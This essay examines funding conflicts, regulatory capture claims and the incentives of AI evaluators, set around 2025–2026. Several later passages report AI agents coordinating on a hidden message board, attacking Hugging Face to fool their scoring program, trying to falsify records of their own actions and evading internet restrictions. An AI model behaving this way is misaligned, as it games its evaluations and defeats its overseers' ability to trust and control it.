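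Her accusation is hard to test from one refusal, because Coefficient may simply think that protests are ineffective or that another group would use the money better. Comparing many applications would be more useful. Her explanation would be more plausible if funders with large AI holdings rejected proposals for a slowdown much more often than equally worried funders without such holdings. Tallinn would not fit her explanation well, since he invested in Anthropic and still pays for efforts to restrict AI.

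Dependence can also narrow the field even when there is no conflict of interest. Coefficient's staff mention in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so a new donor who wants a second opinion may get one that Coefficient has shaped. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that in Washington the new money would reach only a handful of advocacy organisations with "every incentive to guard their turf". Berger has warned his staff against believing that a funder has all the answers and just needs organisations to carry them out.

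Rules about conflicts of interest are patchy, and much depends on voluntary disclosure. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Berger mentions in a footnote to his 2025 letter that his wife works for MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing such conflicts, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and no regulator requires one.

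Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside bodies review the safety claims of major AI companies, and it requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer's budget could therefore fall with Anthropic's share price even if the reviewer owned no shares and took no money from the company. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give and by paying for several years in advance, so that a reviewer would still have money for its next report after publishing a damaging one.

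## What AI companies say about danger compared with what they do

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 that could continue almost any passage in fairly fluent English. The company declined to publish the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and several researchers accused OpenAI of chasing publicity. Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

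Critics still cite GPT-2 as an early case of a company promoting its technology by warning that it was dangerous. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, but it needed investors. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the warnings helped secure the investment, and Microsoft could judge the technology for itself.

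OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model, so the delay is weak evidence that the company believed its own warning. The delay also didn't hold the technology back for long. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

A year later, OpenAI made money from a similar precaution. It kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and charged customers to use it. The company said this let it cut off anyone who misused the model, and that the income would pay for research. Both reasons are plausible, and a company that cared about only one of them would have done the same thing.

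### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

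Many people saw the licensing proposal as a request for protection from competitors, though Altman told the senators that new rules shouldn't stop small companies and open-source developers. A licensing requirement would have burdened OpenAI and Google first, but it would also have let officials decide which other companies could compete with them.

OpenAI was asking for something different in Europe, where it had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023. Officials were considering classing all general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have imposed heavy testing and record-keeping duties. In September 2022, OpenAI sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 left out the blanket classification.

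These positions can be partly reconciled, since the paper came eight months before the Senate hearing and someone can consistently want licences for the most powerful models and light rules for a chatbot. But OpenAI supported a strict rule that Congress was unlikely to pass and resisted one that Europe was close to adopting. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

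The European episode counts against the theory that AI companies want rules to keep out rivals. A high-risk label on every general-purpose model would have hurt small developers the most, so a company that wanted to shut them out should have welcomed it. OpenAI instead behaved like an ordinary business that wanted fewer obligations.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which exempted small developers. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. A start-up that adapted someone else's model would have been covered only if it spent at least $10 million doing so.

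OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also objected. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the tech industry fought this narrow measure "with all their might". Elon Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company xAI.

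Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked legislators to remove a planned new regulator and a provision that let the state punish a company before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it didn't cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

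OpenAI refused to accept a costly rule that would have applied to it and a few rich competitors, which casts doubt on how much it was willing to give up for the safety it had asked Congress for. The refusal doesn't suggest that OpenAI was trying to hurt small firms, since the bill would barely have affected them. Anthropic's letter is modest evidence of sincerity, because the company accepted real duties but first negotiated to remove some of the enforcement.

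Small companies had an indirect reason to worry, because many of them build products on models that Meta publishes for free. Meta trained the largest of these at the time, Llama 3.1, with about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, under half of the bill's threshold. A successor could easily have crossed it. If Meta had then stopped publishing its models for fear of lawsuits, thousands of small firms would have lost a free input, even though the bill did not cover them.

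The requirement that training cost over $100 million also mattered. Computing gets cheaper, so a law with a threshold measured only in calculations can start out exempting small rivals and end up covering them if nobody updates the threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

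California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Developers above the same computing threshold must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed.

The next month Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay that described AI as a mysterious creature and admitted he was afraid. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

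Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and he said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard. This is a convincing reply to what Sacks actually wrote, since Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and trying to ruin them would be strange.

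The charge would be stronger if it were about large rivals. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one meant little extra work for it. A competitor that had invested less in safety would have more to do to comply. Before SB 53 existed, a former congressional staffer interviewed for a study of AI lobbying suggested that big companies might want to write their current practices into law so that they could avoid new spending while competitors had to match them.

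But a company that sincerely thought its safety practices were necessary would also want rivals to adopt them, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't show whether it was motivated by safety or self-interest. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a law that requires it to do something expensive it isn't already doing.

Sacks had his own interests, since his venture firm invests in start-ups. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who ran the interview study, question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, because the companies and investors making them seem to benefit. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Altman.

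### What the industry mostly lobbies for

The traditional theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes fast, officials know less than the companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. In Stigler's version, established companies ask for strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and Sacks accused Anthropic of much the same thing.

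Two studies suggest that AI companies more often push the other way. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news stories about AI policy. They recorded how companies or governments bent the rules, from lobbying to ignoring existing law, and how people justified it. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers and their colleagues had built.

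Forty-nine of the stories contained at least one such argument. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 stories, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest came third, and the claim that rules make companies or countries less competitive appeared in 12 stories. The researchers sorted the arguments into 11 types, none of which was that AI is dangerous.

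Warnings about AI's dangers do not appear here, though one would expect at least some if they were the industry's main tool for shaping the law. The fear expressed is of losing. The researchers' national-interest category, for example, includes warnings about "falling behind" and "the AI race". A company can frighten a politician about China as easily as about extinction, and fear of China leads to fewer rules.

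The study can't rule out the fear-mongering theory, however, partly because its categories drew on earlier work about tobacco, oil and drug companies, which usually denied that their products were harmful. The list therefore includes "undermining risks" but has no category for exaggerating them, though "hyping technologies" comes close. A coder who read about a company calling for strict rules because of the risk of extinction might not have recorded any justification for capture.

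The results also depended heavily on the choice of stories. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two people read each story separately. At first they picked exactly the same methods of influence for only 21 of the 100 stories and had none in common for 35, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their newest Reuters stories date from half a year before Sacks's accusation.

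The earlier interviews avoid some of these problems. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts in government, universities and think tanks about AI lobbying, and deliberately excluded anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the people in the 17 interviews feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening.

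One doubter argued that AI developers had no profits to protect yet. That may have been true in early 2024, but it is hard to say of a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026. The other argued that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. That still makes sense for a start-up, but not for Meta or a Chinese developer with state support.

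Some of the lobbying came from smaller firms. Two experts brought up Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government minister, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public support it much less in private. They add that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company can ask for regulation while its trade association opposes it.

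AI companies can use their safety work to argue against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use privacy tools, model tests and alignment techniques partly to influence how the law applies to them. A company that says it has already dealt with a danger gives officials a reason not to intervene. Exaggerating the danger would weaken the company's case, because it benefits when people believe the danger is under control.

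### From Mythos Preview to "pacing"

Amodei warned about AI repeatedly in the year his company sold its shares to the public. In January 2026 he gave Axios an early look at a 38-page essay about dangers to civilisation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced him as the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business", so readers received the warning together with favourable publicity for his company. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as "a positioning statement". Neither article shows that Amodei wrote it to win customers.

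In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the general public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Critics called this marketing. As with GPT-2, the company said its model was too dangerous to release, and the press coverage publicised how powerful it was.

Anthropic had paying customers in 2026, so holding back its best model, Mythos Preview, cost it sales. Outsiders also checked its claim that the model was dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a long simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the network had no active defenders. This shows that Anthropic didn't invent the danger for publicity, although it may well have enjoyed the publicity.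 A company short of computing power might also have limited access to an expensive model for that reason alone.

Amodei then used the model to argue for a law. In June, he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which calls Mythos Preview "perhaps the most emblematic example" of AI's power and risks. He proposed that outside testers examine every model above a computing threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up AI research in ways that worsen the other dangers. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

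Amodei's proposal would require companies that build advanced models to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A developer that publishes its weights can't do that, so unless the law made an exception, it would end free models at the frontier, some of which compete with Anthropic. This is the kind of fine print that Bruce Yandle recommended treating with suspicion. The safety argument for the requirement is that nobody can recall a published model.

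*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei proposed three steps. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work permanently inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

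He also wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. The comparison seems exaggerated, since Anthropic itself was publishing alignment research on such models. A cynic would add that in 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI and a pause would have kept it there, whereas by September 2026 it had one of the strongest models. But AI had also become far more capable, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, so a sincere person could easily have changed his mind.

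Three days after the essay appeared, Nafeez Ahmed's *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026) accused AI firms of invoking unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* says the corporate version of the warning helps hype Anthropic's listing, although its author thinks most people who issue such warnings are sincere.

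Whether the various proposals would really restrict smaller rivals depends on where each one draws the line.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Would small rivals escape? |
|---|---|---|
| EU plan to class all general-purpose AI as high-risk | Every developer | No, and OpenAI lobbied against it |
| Altman's licence (2023) | Developers of the most capable models | Probably, but he named no threshold |
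| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers that spend over $100 million on a model | Yes, except those relying on free models from a large developer |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | From the main duties, yes |
| Amodei's testing law (June 2026) | Developers above a computing threshold | Yes at first, but not if they publish very large models |
| Amodei's pacing plan (September 2026) | Frontier AI companies | Yes, until they approach the frontier |

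Companies just behind the leaders have the most reason to complain, because they have the money to catch up but would have to slow down before they did. Ordinary start-ups would mostly benefit from thresholds like these. Slower progress at the frontier could even help companies that copy the leaders, because they would have less catching up to do.

### Scott Alexander's case against the corporate plot

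Alexander published his argument in October 2026, between Amodei's essay and the listing. He rejects the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture for three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, the company leaders were worried long before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first reason, he cites several well-known individuals and a survey of AI researchers. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could be catastrophic. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. If commercial interest were producing the alarm, one would expect LeCun to be more alarmed than Hinton and Bengio.

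Alexander overstates this slightly when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google for about ten years and left in 2023 to speak freely. But leaving makes his warning more credible, because he gave up a well-paid position to issue it. Three famous people are a tiny sample, and all three had reputations to think about. The argument is strong against the idea that companies made up the danger, but weaker against the idea that they exploit it, since a company can profit from a fear that independent experts share.

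Amodei's early views are better documented. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to make advanced AI safe. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the growing number of AI organisations could be brought to cooperate on safety.

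That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to keep competition from becoming a dangerous arms race. According to Hedley, whose account Alexander takes from the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

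This is good evidence about the pacing plan in particular. Amodei already wanted AI companies to coordinate nine years before he proposed it in public, and the colleague who cared most about winning saw no commercial advantage in it. It is therefore hard to argue that Amodei thought of the idea to raise Anthropic's share price.

A sincere belief can later become commercially useful. A doctor might believe for 20 years that most people lack vitamin D, and then start a company that sells it. She didn't invent the belief for money, but she might still quote the most alarming studies in her advertisements, or stop reading the ones that contradict her. Amodei's record from 2013 doesn't show whether he exaggerates in 2026, or why he chose September to publish the essay.

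The third reason, that the plot would be stupid, is persuasive for regulatory capture. By October 2025 Anthropic's warnings had made an enemy of the president's AI adviser, which would make it harder for the company to control a federal regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other groups might capture a regulator that AI companies had helped to create. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, so they would have an obvious reason to lobby a powerful AI regulator too.

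The argument is much weaker for publicity. GPT-2 brought OpenAI worldwide attention at almost no cost, and copying that approach would not have been foolish. People also follow commercial strategies that turn out badly. In late 2026, Zvi cited a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. If the companies had been using fear to sell AI, this opposition would be a damaging side effect, but they might not have foreseen it.

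Zvi writes that current employees of AI companies seldom discuss extinction in public because the companies discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He thinks this is especially true of Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let thousands of worried engineers talk to reporters. But companies also like to control their message, and a chief executive can pair a warning with a reassuring plan. The employees' silence is therefore evidence that companies aren't trying to cause as much alarm as possible, but weaker evidence that they aren't using alarm in a more controlled way.

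Share prices reveal little about how these warnings affect the companies' value. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. Private funding rounds take place months apart, with new products and revenue figures in between. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, but they are too big for an effect to show in their own share prices. If a company worth $2.5 trillion owned $150 billion of Anthropic, and a warning made that stake 5% more valuable, the owner's shares should rise by 0.3%, which is less than they often move on a day without news.

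### What the pauses cost and what the pledges were worth

OpenAI gave up training time in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

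These acts were expensive enough to count as evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, because a delay gives rivals time to win customers. But a company that cared only about money might also have paused. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, regulators and senators were asking questions, and a second attack could have led to enormous lawsuits. The shelved model was also an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, so the company lost the extra sales from an improvement rather than its main source of income.

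The pauses count against the theory that AI companies warn of danger simply because it is good advertising. If that were the only reason, OpenAI could have announced the alarming test results and sold the model anyway.

Other promises didn't last. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to research how to control superintelligent AI and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections.

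Anthropic's retreat was more striking because the company had built its reputation on the promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and for more than two years this pledge helped it attract the safety-minded recruits whom Amodei describes. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It announced Mythos Preview six weeks later, so it withdrew the pledge around the time keeping it might have become expensive.

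Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion if its rivals also pause and $10 billion if they don't, and the company values the extra safety at $5 billion. It would pause with its rivals but not alone. In 2026, Anthropic acted as such a company would when it dropped a unilateral pledge and then asked for a coordinated slowdown.

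A company that placed no value on safety could make the same request if it expected the negotiations to fail, since it would get the credit without having to slow down. But it would have little reason to invite outsiders in to check on it, because they might find something embarrassing. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is therefore more informative than its essays, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will embed evaluators too. How informative the commitment is depends on whether the evaluators can publish a damaging report without the company's permission and whether the company can ask them to leave.

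## Firms and institutes that test, audit, insure and secure AI systems

Evaluators who work inside AI companies would be joining a business that already attracts a lot of money. A developer can hire a firm to attack its model before launch. A bank that uses the model can buy software that blocks malicious instructions or records what an AI agent does. Other firms audit companies against a set of safety rules, and a few sell insurance against an AI system's mistakes. Many of these firms gain customers because people fear AI. But a customer who pays for a test often hopes to hear that its product is safe, so firms can have a financial incentive to reassure as well as to alarm.

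### Where the money goes

New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) lists recent investments in firms that test, audit, insure or secure AI systems. The seven largest rounds it dates to the first half of 2026 total $568 million, about as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

| Company | What it sells | Raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Rankings of AI models | $150 million |
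| Goodfire | Tools for seeing what happens inside a model | $150 million |
| Braintrust | Testing and monitoring | $80 million |
| Arcade.dev | Control over what AI agents can access | $60 million |
| WitnessAI | Security for businesses that use AI | $58 million |
| Gray Swan | Simulated attacks on models and agents | $40 million |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring | $30 million |

New Market Pitch sells a report on this market, so it gains if readers think the market is booming. It says money is flowing into nine of the ten kinds of product it examines. Its funding figures deserve more trust than its growth forecasts, because investors would notice errors in the figures, and nobody can check the forecasts yet.

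Some of these products also fit the label "AI safety" only loosely. LMArena ranks models by which answers users prefer, which has little to do with preventing harm. Braintrust and Fiddler AI mostly help companies notice when their AI stops working properly. Without those three companies, the total falls to $308 million.

Large security companies have been buying smaller ones. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. That September, CrowdStrike moved to buy Pangea, reportedly for $260 million, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. According to New Market Pitch, the acquirers are interested because heads of security already have a budget and can treat AI as one more thing to protect.

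Most of their customers worry about leaked data and fraud rather than extinction. Pindrop, for example, detects faked voices on phone calls and earns more than $100 million a year from subscriptions. A bank can count fraudulent calls before and after it installs such a product, so it can judge the product much better than the buyer of a typical credence good can.

Insurers, by contrast, lose money if they underestimate a danger. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $50 million if an AI system causes an accident, and thinks the chance of a claim is 1% a year. It must charge at least $500,000 a year to break even. If the real chance is 3%, it will lose $1 million a year on average at that price, so it has a good reason to estimate the chance accurately. But that reason disappears for a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt the insurer, because it can't lose more than it has.

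A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Some established insurers evidently see AI as a risk to avoid rather than a business opportunity. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

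### Laws that create customers

A law can create demand for audits among companies that wouldn't otherwise buy them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would give auditors steady work. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state but wouldn't require anyone to hire them.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. An early version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A certificate that helps in court is valuable even if the certifier barely looked at the system, so a developer with a choice of certifiers would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. The state could withdraw its approval only after noticing the leniency.

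The White House accord of September 2026 also includes an external auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia's signature is a little surprising, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had accused others in the industry of creating a problem to create demand.

Would-be auditors take part in these debates. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in an article that embedded evaluators are "necessary for meaningful external testing". Apollo would be an obvious candidate for that work. The next day its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

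Still, Apollo is right in its main argument that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so an evaluator with access only to finished products would never have seen that model.

Auditors would also make little money from auditing frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If ten frontier developers each spent $2 million a year on audits, the market would be worth $20 million. If 10,000 businesses that use AI each had to buy a $20,000 audit, the market would be worth $200 million. A purely self-interested auditor should therefore lobby for rules that cover as many companies as possible, and care less about how strict the rules are.

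### Gray Swan and the sponsor of SB 1047

The clearest case of a possible conflict of interest involves Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill with the annual audit requirement. In July 2024, while legislators were still debating the bill, a start-up that Hendrycks had co-founded and partly owned, Gray Swan, publicly launched as a seller of AI safety tools.

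The technology site Pirate Wires and other opponents of the bill argued that Hendrycks was campaigning for a law that would send customers to his company. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and challenging the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their AI investments.

The critics had a fair point about the conflict of interest, and Hendrycks should have dealt with it before the bill's opponents raised it. But he had been warning about AI for years before Gray Swan existed, and the Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He can hardly have invented the concern to sell the company's products. It is also unclear how much of the auditing Gray Swan would have done, since testing a model for weaknesses by attacking it is different from checking whether a developer has followed its safety plan.

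Hendrycks may have given up a lot of money. If investors received a fifth of Gray Swan for their $40 million in May 2026, the company was worth $200 million and a 5% stake was worth $10 million. He couldn't have known that in 2024, and he gave up his shares only after the criticism, so he may have been trying to save the bill. But someone who had campaigned for the bill mainly to make his shares more valuable would have kept them.

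Gray Swan did well despite the governor's veto. The company says every major frontier AI company uses its platform, according to New Market Pitch.

According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. This gave the non-profit a reason to sound worried whatever happened to Gray Swan. Selling the shares did not remove that incentive, though it is much weaker for Hendrycks personally.

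### Who pays the evaluators

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, which does similar work, asks for payment.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes how METR would use the money to test whether AI can act as an autonomous agent, while the research institute RAND worked on misuse. The other supporters METR names include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

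METR won't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its policy used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. She cited this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The ban could now cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's employees may soon be among the biggest donors to AI safety.

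However, it doesn't cover investors such as Tallinn. METR's supporters include donors who followed the recommendations of his Survival and Flourishing Fund. Companies also let METR use their models for free in its general research, not just in tests.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an ordinary industry. Apollo refuses contracts that make payment depend on the result, and it refuses grants and investments from companies it tests. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation. Not every safety firm is as strict about investors. Goodfire, whose tools could be used to inspect Anthropic's models, accepted an investment from Anthropic.

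Apollo Research began with a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public mission alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) described AI safety as a future "large market" that it intended to "build out and shape". It now sells tools for monitoring AI coding agents, so some of its customers may buy more when they are worried, while others would like good test results. Its investors include Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes AI safety grants.

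To protect its mission, Apollo Research reserved a seat on its three-person board for a director independent of the company and its funders. Its first holder was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his alarming forecasts. He is unlikely to let Apollo go easy on AI companies, but he seems less likely to stop it from exaggerating the risks of AI.

| Evaluator | Main income | Money from companies it tests | What it discloses |
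|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations and individual donors | No, but free use of models | Major supporters, its policy on conflicts, and free credits |
| Apollo Research | Clients, investors and some philanthropy | Yes, at market prices | Investors and rules on conflicts, but not what each client pays |
| Redwood Research | Mostly grants, including from Coefficient Giving | None for the Hugging Face investigation | Tax filings, which don't name donors |
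| Irregular | Venture capital and clients | Yes | Main investors, but not what each client pays |

Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, depends heavily on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may reflect accounting, since non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Stan reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That would last about 12 years at its 2024 rate of spending, so Redwood wouldn't need to please Coefficient again for a long time unless it grew.

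### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked.

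The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report. The investigators could print only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

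They also depended on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying but admitted they couldn't rule it out. They had no access to the model that made up the other 95%.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had pointed out the same weakness before the attack: METR had reduced its dependence on any one donor, but it still needed AI companies to let it in, and no law obliged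 them to. An evaluator can therefore lose access even if it works unpaid.

The outcome is some evidence that the investigators resisted this pressure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two from METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". This was her personal view, but OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed it. When the investigators complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI increased the number of transcripts it gave them from about 285 to about 1,300.

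Critics might suspect the opposite bias, toward exaggerating the danger, because Coefficient funds Redwood and used to employ Cotra, and a funder that fears AI might like a frightening report. But the report includes details that someone looking for the most frightening story would have left out. Agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, but the investigators wrote that every successful case they found was small and easy to spot. They also found no agent that had managed to delete its messages.

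A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. That standard seems right to me for serious incidents, but companies can easily avoid such scrutiny when it is voluntary.

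### Irregular and the tests that reached real companies

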